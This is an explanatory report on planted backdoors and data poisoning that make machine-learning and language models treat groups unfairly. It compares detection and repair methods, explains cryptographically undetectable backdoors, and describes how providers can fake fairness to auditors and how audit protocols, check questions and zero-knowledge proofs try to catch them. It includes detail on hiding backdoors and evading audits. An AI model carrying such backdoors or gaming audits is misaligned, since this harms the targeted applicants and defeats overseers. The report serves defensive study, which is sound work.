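A defender may still be able to detect direct tampering without the original model for comparison. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for the team's own neuron-editing attack, and these flagged 91.4% of altered checkpoints and 9.7% of unaltered ones. If 1 checkpoint in 100 had such a backdoor, a flagged checkpoint would have only about a 9% chance of containing one.

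Even a correct warning may be of limited use to the defender. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection techniques on a range of attacks, including one designed to evade them. Some techniques detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A company with only that warning would know to stop using the model, but not which applicants to reconsider.

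### Removing the fault

A company might prefer to repair a suspect model without first finding the trigger, but ordinary safety training isn't enough. *The Trigger in the Haystack* cites experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

In fine-pruning, the defender runs the model on clean inputs, removes neurons that are rarely active, and fine-tunes what remains. The idea is that a backdoor may depend on neurons that do little until the trigger appears.

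Luo and Shu weakened the attack by pruning 30% of their model after its second update, but a trigger in the image still produced the attacker's answer for 76.6% of the targeted women, down from 94.8%. The triggered gap fell from 14.6 to 5.7 points. The first drop is probably real, since the percentages match 73 and 59 out of 77 women. The second is much less certain, because a gap measured on so few people has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

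Luo and Shu suggest that pruning fails because their attack spreads the harmful behaviour across the model's representations instead of relying on a few neurons. The gap between men and women is also a poor measure of repair here, because it would shrink not only if the trigger stopped harming women but also if pruning made the model worse for men.

Das and colleagues tested two other defences on their slanted language models. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal state changes more smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause abrupt changes. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a trusted model beside it. Whenever the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the trusted model, CleanGen uses the trusted model's word instead.

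The table shows results for the negative slants. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Ranges cover the two kinds of training example.

| Attack | Negativity, no repair | Negativity, CROW | Negativity, CleanGen | MMLU, CROW | MMLU, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.17–0.21 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 | 40% | 46% |
| EmbedX | 0.21–0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 38% | 45% |
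| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37–0.48 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.13–0.14 | 33–40% | 46% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 | 32% | 46–47% |
| Preference training | 0.26–0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13–0.14 | 29% | 46% |

The paper's summary row gives 24% for the last two attacks under CleanGen, but every individual result it summarises is at least 44%. The table therefore uses averages of the individual results.

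CROW did little against virtual prompt injection, the strongest attack. In one case it made the slant worse, raising negativity about Joe Biden from 0.45 to 0.67. It also damaged every model, but without a test of CROW on a clean model, the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from removing the backdoor.

CleanGen worked far better, but it keeps two models in memory and roughly doubles the computation. The test also gave it ideal conditions, because the trusted model was the exact original from which Das and colleagues had made the poisoned ones. A company with a clean original may have downloaded the fine-tuned version for its extra skills, which CleanGen might remove along with the slant. The poisoned models were slanted on topics, so it is unclear how well either repair would work on a model that treats one group worse.

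In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues reported trying to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state as it runs. One steering direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had used in a detector for backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

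A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger has already solved much of the problem. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so other repairs may do more damage than their MMLU scores suggest.

### Testing with matched prompts

A tester can avoid these technical problems by looking for the harm directly. In a matched-prompt test, the prompts in each pair differ only in the group. Al Mamun and colleagues showed the harm in their CV-screening system by changing only the name of the university.

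Only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of unequal treatment. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the target-group version gets the worse outcome, and c the share in which only the comparison-group version does. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection:

pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × (b + c) ÷ (b − c)²

For the medical chatbot that refused some South Asian patients' questions, b is 23% and c is near zero, so about 34 pairs would be enough. Random variation in a model's answers raises the number needed. If b is 10% and c is 5%, the tester needs about 470 pairs. Detecting the same 5-point gap between separate groups of applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 55%, would take far more, about 1,530 people per group.

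The advantage is greatest when the trigger is rare. In the earlier audit example, an ordinary audit needed about 21,000 target-group cases to detect the 1-point gap caused by a trigger in 2% of them. A tester could instead copy real applications from the target group, changing only the group in each copy. Any trigger phrase then appears in both versions but harms only the target-group one. If the model otherwise treats the two versions identically, b is 1% and c is zero, so about 780 pairs are enough. If unrelated variation adds 5 percentage points to both b and c, the tester needs about 8,600 pairs.

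This works only if the trigger occurs in the letters that the tester copies. If the adversary adds the trigger after the audit, the tester has to guess it and include it in both versions. For topics, dialects and common phrases, the tester can list contexts and try each one with each group. Fifty groups and 200 contexts make 10,000 combinations. After correcting for that many tests, detecting a gap like the medical chatbot's would take about 100 pairs per combination, or a million pairs in all. The tester can use fewer pairs by trying a few dozen for each combination, then retesting the suspicious combinations with new prompts.

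Changing only the group can be difficult. A different first name may also suggest a different age or social class, so the tester should use several names for each group. The tester can easily edit a CV but can't simply change the patient's sex in a close-up photograph of a mole. If another AI model scores the answers, the tester should hide the group from it where possible, because that model's own bias could create a gap between the groups' scores.

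### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues used digital signatures to prove that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The attacker adds a signature check to an honest model. If certain details of the input form a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. In a job application, the signature could be spread across tiny changes to many numbers. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, so no realistic number of test prompts will reveal it. Seeing one signed application doesn't help the tester create another.

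The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, that the tester has limited computing power, and that the tester can only query the model. Someone who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

A second proof covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data, but only for a few simple kinds of model whose training starts by drawing random numbers that then stay fixed. A dishonest trainer can draw those numbers from a rigged distribution, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can efficiently distinguish it from the honest one. The proof doesn't cover today's large language models, so it doesn't rule out finding backdoors in them by inspection.

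These results matter less for planted unfairness than they might seem to, because an undetectable backdoor needs a trigger that ordinary users almost never produce. That excludes dialects, topics and common phrases. If ordinary users set off a backdoor in 1% of their inputs, a tester who compared the model with an honestly trained one on 300 random inputs would have a 95% chance of seeing a difference. The adversary instead has to get a signature into each victim's job application. The resulting rejections would appear in the employer's records, where someone comparing the right groups could find them even though testing the model would reveal nothing.

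It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and other colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose that the correct score for an applicant is a simple weighted sum of the numbers in their application, x. The defender chooses a list of random numbers, r, and asks the model to score x + r and r separately. For a weighted sum:

score(x) = score(x + r) − score(r)

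Both inputs look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. If the model is wrong about 1% of such inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. Repeating it five times with new random numbers and taking the middle result reduces the risk to less than 0.01%.

The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights or know anything about the backdoor. But the method works only if the correct answers at least approximately follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a weighted sum or a polynomial. Nobody knows such a rule for judging a covering letter, and adding random numbers to a letter would turn it into nonsense.

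### Defences by type of attack

In the table below, "untested" marks combinations for which the studies discussed report no experiment.

| Defence | Poisoning without a trigger | Group-blind backdoor | Group-specific backdoor | Refusals or slant in a language model | Stereotypes in harmless-looking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each source | Should help if set within each group | Untested | Gap halved when poison fell from 15% to 1% | Weak, as 20 examples can be enough | Untested |
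| Deleting unusual examples | Also deletes minority examples | Designed for this | Little effect on Luo and Shu's attack | Untested | Untested |
| Log-linearity score | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Flagged 15 of 24 datasets |
| Trigger reconstruction | Not applicable | 94–99% accurate | 54–58% accurate, or 70% searching by group | Topic triggers: toy cases only | Not applicable |
| Microsoft's scanner | Not applicable | Effective, by Microsoft's account | Untested | Untested | Not applicable |
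| Comparing neurons with the original | Untested | Helped an auditor | Untested | Untested | Helped with subliminal learning; stereotypes untested |
| Fine-pruning | Untested | Designed for this | Weakened Luo and Shu's attack | Untested | Untested |
| CROW | Untested | Designed for this | Untested | Failed on the strongest slant and damaged the models | Untested |
| CleanGen | Untested | Designed for this | Untested | Removed the slant, with a clean original | Untested |
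| Steering | Not applicable | Failed without the trigger | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Matched prompts | Should work for the right group | Shows no gap, as both groups suffer | Works only if the prompts contain the trigger | Works for the right group and topic | Should work for the right group |

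## Can outside audits and legal duties catch a provider that cheats?

An outside auditor has a reasonable chance of catching a provider that changes its model's answers during an audit. It is much harder to catch a provider that leaves the answers unchanged but whose model treats people worse only when the input contains a trigger. Legal duties could help, but the EU has agreed to postpone the most relevant ones, and US agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rule against unequal effects.

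### How a provider can fake fairness

Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair to an auditor. Most outside auditors can only send questions and read the answers. They often have to announce an audit in advance, and their questions may arrive in one batch from a known account. A provider that recognises those questions can send them to a fairer copy of the model, or change a few answers, while the public keeps getting the original. A provider with a fair model would give the same answers, so the answers alone can't show whether the public is getting a fair model.

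Volkswagen's engine software and Uber's Greyball worked in a similar way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

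Faking a fairness score takes few changes. Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider must alter at least this many answers:

answers to alter = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups by altering two answers. In the earlier audit of 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from the target group, a provider could hide 10 points by changing 100 of that group's rejections to approvals, which is 1% of all the answers.

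### Planting check questions

An auditor can mix in some check questions whose real answers they already know, perhaps because they asked the public version of the service while posing as an ordinary customer. If the provider gives a different answer during the audit, the auditor has caught it. The chance of catching it at least once is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

- n is the number of answers in the audit.
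- m is the number of answers that the provider alters.
- k is the number of check questions.
- q is the probability that the provider can't tell a check question from the others.

Suppose the provider alters 2% of its answers and can't recognise any check questions, so q is 1. Each check then has a 98% chance of missing the fraud. With 50 checks, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98^50, or 36%, so the auditor has a 64% chance of detecting it. With 150 checks, the chance of detection rises to 95%. If the provider recognises one check in five, q is 0.8 and the chance of detection falls to 55% with 50 checks and 91% with 150.

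The auditor's chance of catching a provider that cheats depends on where it puts its checks as well as how many it makes. In the audit of 10,000 answers, the provider altered only 1% of them, so 50 checks spread at random would catch it 39% of the time. But those alterations affect 10% of the target group's answers. If the provider lowered the comparison group's approvals instead, it would have to alter 900 of that group's 9,000 answers, also 10%. With 25 checks in each group, the auditor would catch either method, or a mixture of the two, at least 92% of the time.

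The formula assumes that any mismatch proves cheating. But an honest provider will also produce some mismatches if the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, or if the auditor's "known" answers are human judgements. Check questions can also be hard to submit. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but an auditor may have no way to pose as a customer of a hiring tool sold only to large employers.

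### Hiding the real questions

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed an audit in which the provider never learns which of its answers the auditor reads:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which prevents it from changing any of them later.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
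4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and compares the answers to any check questions with the known ones.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor encrypts a list that has a one in the position of the case they want and zeros everywhere else. The provider can't decrypt this list but can still combine it with its table of answers. The auditor then decrypts the result to get the one answer they wanted. The provider doesn't find out which case the auditor chose, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit.

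The added work is small. Retrieving one answer from a 128 KiB table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, takes about a millisecond. Beyond that, the provider mainly has to answer more cases.

Because the provider can't patch just the cases in the sample, it has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set, with a safety margin in case a random sample shows a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues calculated how this would affect a provider trying to hide half of its unfairness from an auditor with 50 check questions. They set q at 0.8 and made the candidate set twice the size of the sample.

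| Data and groups | True gap (points) | Altered, questions known | Altered, questions hidden | Detected, questions known | Detected, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

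These figures probably overstate the benefit. The counts of altered answers are for a provider that removes its entire gap, although it needed to hide only half. The researchers used complete fairness as the target because the safety margin formula is so cautious that it gave a target beyond complete fairness in all seven published comparisons. A provider willing to accept an 80% chance of passing the COMPAS audit would need to alter only about 95 answers, by an ordinary sampling calculation. The auditor would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, compared with 68% when the provider knows the questions.

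The provider also knows the full candidate set, so it could behave fairly on those cases and unfairly on all others. The check questions are the only test of whether its answers in the audit match what the public gets.

### Checking answers against labelled data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues worked out how an auditor can detect a provider that lies, using cases labelled with the correct decision from an independent source. The auditor collects these cases in secret, sends them to the provider without the labels, and measures both the gap between groups and the share of wrong answers. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so if the error rate exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the provider manipulated the audit.

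The labels have to stay secret, or the provider could tailor its answers to them. The method also fails if the correct decisions show no gap between the groups. In that case, moving the answers towards equality doesn't move them away from the labels, and may bring them closer.

The researchers tested the method on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. To fake fairness, they used four standard techniques for repairing unfair models. A provider could typically hide 10 to 20 points of unfairness. As the number of cases increased, up to 5,000, the amount it could hide fell to zero in the test of detecting whether someone in a photograph was smiling, but not in the other tests.

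Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict error limit. On harder tasks, a dishonest provider can pass off altered answers as ordinary mistakes. Suppose an auditor accepts an error rate of up to 15%, and the provider's real model is wrong 12% of the time. In an audit of 1,000 cases, the provider can alter 30 answers without exceeding the limit, even if every change is a new mistake. If 200 of the cases come from the target group, those 30 changes can raise that group's approval rate by 15 percentage points.

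A stricter threshold would catch more fraud but would also accuse honest providers. The theory assumes that an honest model always passes, but in the tests that increased the number of cases, the researchers set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained. An honest provider with an average model would fail. Few regulators could accept that, so the threshold would have to be looser, and a cheating provider could hide more.

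### Sharing an audit when some auditors are dishonest

A hospital or an employer may have too few cases, or too unusual a mix of people, to audit a model alone. Several of them could pool their results, but one of them might secretly work for the provider. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, published a protocol for this situation in October 2026:

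1. In each round, every auditor puts a fixed number of its own cases to the model (300 in the tests).
2. It sends the other auditors four counts: the number of cases from each group, and how many of them received a favourable answer. The cases themselves stay private.
3. Each auditor compares every other auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. It looks for a change in the mix of groups or in either group's rate of favourable answers, and records the largest change, S, in standard deviations.
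4. It gives the new counts a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)², adds up everyone's weighted counts, and calculates the gap.

An honest auditor draws its cases at random from the same collection each time, so its counts should stay fairly stable. The dishonest auditors in the study invent new counts every round to cancel out the honest ones' findings. Comparing auditors with their own past also avoids penalising an honest hospital just because its patients differ from everyone else's.

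In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Twenty honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones audited the model, which passed if the estimated gap was 5 points or less. The table shows how often an unfair model passed. The median and the trimmed mean are standard ways to reduce the influence of extreme reports.

| Occupation guessed | True gap between men and women (points) | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | New protocol |
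|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 27.2 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Physician | 14.8 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Teacher | 6.3 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

Exchanging counts adds almost no overhead, but the auditors need a lot of data. In the nurse and physician tests, the honest auditors together ran about 95,000 biographies through the model.

These results depend on the attackers changing their reports from round to round. Biswas and colleagues argue that a consistent liar could not respond to the honest reports, but a colluding auditor would not need to, because the provider can measure its own gap and tell the auditor what to report from the start. An honest auditor's counts vary by chance, with a typical S of about 1.3 and a weight of about 0.2. A liar who repeated the same false counts every round would have an S near zero and a weight near 1. In the physician test, one such liar among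 20 honest auditors could cancel the whole gap by always reporting favourable rates of about 80% for women and 20% for men.

The protocol also assumes that the dishonest auditors don't cooperate with each other, that nobody can join under several names, and that the provider answers auditors exactly as it answers the public. It therefore addresses corrupt auditors but not the original problem of fairwashing, which requires other methods.

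### Proving which model is in use

Cryptography can stop a provider from using one model for the audit and another for the public, without forcing it to reveal either. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, using an insurance company as an example. The company publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes its choice of model but reveals nothing about it. It then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model passes the test without revealing the weights. Later, each customer can receive a proof that the same model decided their claim.

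This closes a gap in the other protocols, but the proofs take a lot of computation. *FairZK* (2025) reports a system that proves a model's fairness from its weights and some summary information about the inputs, instead of running the model on test cases. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights, the largest any such system had handled. Llama-3.1-8B is about 170 times larger.

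A provider can mislead an audit even when the cryptographic proof of the result is valid. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who sees the test cases before committing to a model can train one that behaves well on those cases and badly on others of the same kind. One of their models could pass an audit that required 99% accuracy, but scored about 30% on new cases. The same approach worked against fairness audits. The proof is still valid because the model does achieve the reported result on the test cases.

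Three of the nine published schemes examined were vulnerable. Another three would be vulnerable if auditors used public test data, as the schemes' designers suggest. Statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data don't solve the problem, because the provider can prepare training data that passes them too.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test cases, which the auditor uses only once. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes such an audit will also meet the standard on new cases from the same population, within a small margin of error. The hidden-question audit doesn't meet this condition, because the provider sees all the candidate cases before it answers.

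### When no question contains the trigger

None of these protocols exposes a backdoor if its trigger is missing from the audit questions. The provider can answer every question honestly, so m is zero and the detection formula gives 1 − 1^k, which is zero for any number of checks. Hiding the questions doesn't help when every answer is genuine. The labelled cases show a normal error rate, and honest auditors who pool their counts conclude that the model is fair. A cryptographic proof would correctly confirm that the public gets the audited model, but that model contains the backdoor.

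Fresh test cases help only if the trigger occurs naturally in the population, and even then a rare trigger barely changes the average. Two of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues examined keep checking the model while it is in use, so they could include triggered cases that someone creates after the first audit. If those cases were rare, they too would barely change the average.

Commitments are still useful once someone suspects cheating. If an applicant's letter seems to have set off a trigger, an investigator can require the provider to rerun the committed model on that letter with only the applicant's group changed. Without a commitment, the provider could secretly replace the model and destroy the evidence.

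### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or judge people's creditworthiness. Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions, since they need that data to compare groups.

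Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and against tampering with the pre-trained components they build on.

These duties are quite well suited to an honest provider with a dishonest supplier, but less suited to a dishonest provider, because Article 15 mainly covers unauthorised third parties and Article 10 mainly covers data. A provider that edited its model's weights directly could still have clean datasets. A general chatbot also isn't automatically high-risk, so planted refusals like those in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiments could fall outside both articles.

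These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act won't require an outside audit of most hiring tools, because their providers are allowed to assess their own compliance. Its main threat to a cheat comes after someone raises a concern, when authorities can demand the documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and one that gives the authorities misleading information risks up to €7.5 million or 1%.

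Older EU laws against discrimination apply to employers that use AI. A rejected applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. This helps applicants who can't look inside the model, but they still need enough evidence to suggest discrimination.

### Intent and unequal effect in US law

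US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or religion, and it requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. The employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

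Planted unfairness against a protected group is disparate treatment if the employer is behind it. Victims can then claim damages that aren't available for disparate impact, including punitive damages. But they would have to prove intent, which a backdoor conceals. If a supplier planted the unfairness without the employer's knowledge, the employer didn't intend it, and disparate impact may be the only claim against the employer.

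This distinction mattered in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company that sells hiring software. In 2024, a federal court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. In 2025, it let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Nobody in that case has shown that Workday planted anything, but applicants facing a real backdoor would have the same difficulty proving intent.

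The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based on it alone. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the 2026 opinion against the four-fifths guidelines went further.

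The statute still allows disparate impact claims in employment, so applicants can sue without the EEOC's help. Some states have their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it.

The change in enforcement reduces the pressure to look for planted unfairness, because an agency investigating an unexplained gap might eventually have found its cause. But disparate impact claims could never catch every case. The applicant normally needs statistics showing a substantial difference between groups, so the 1-point gap in the earlier audit example would not be enough. Federal employment law also doesn't protect every group an adversary might target. It covers religion, for example, but not support for a political party or a degree from a particular university.

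### What the new White House audits cover

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes outside audits. Deadlines followed in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

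The accord does not seem to explicitly cover fairness between groups or deliberate tampering with models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's subjects as models' capabilities and alignment, risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. A company could reasonably treat a backdoor as a failure of alignment, but the summary mentions no obligation to do so.

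The auditor judges whether the company's own controls work, so if a company has no control that looks for planted unfairness, its auditor has no such control to assess. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, and it doesn't bind the many smaller firms that sell hiring and lending tools built on these companies' models. The six could still add tests for tampering and unequal treatment to the standards due in January.
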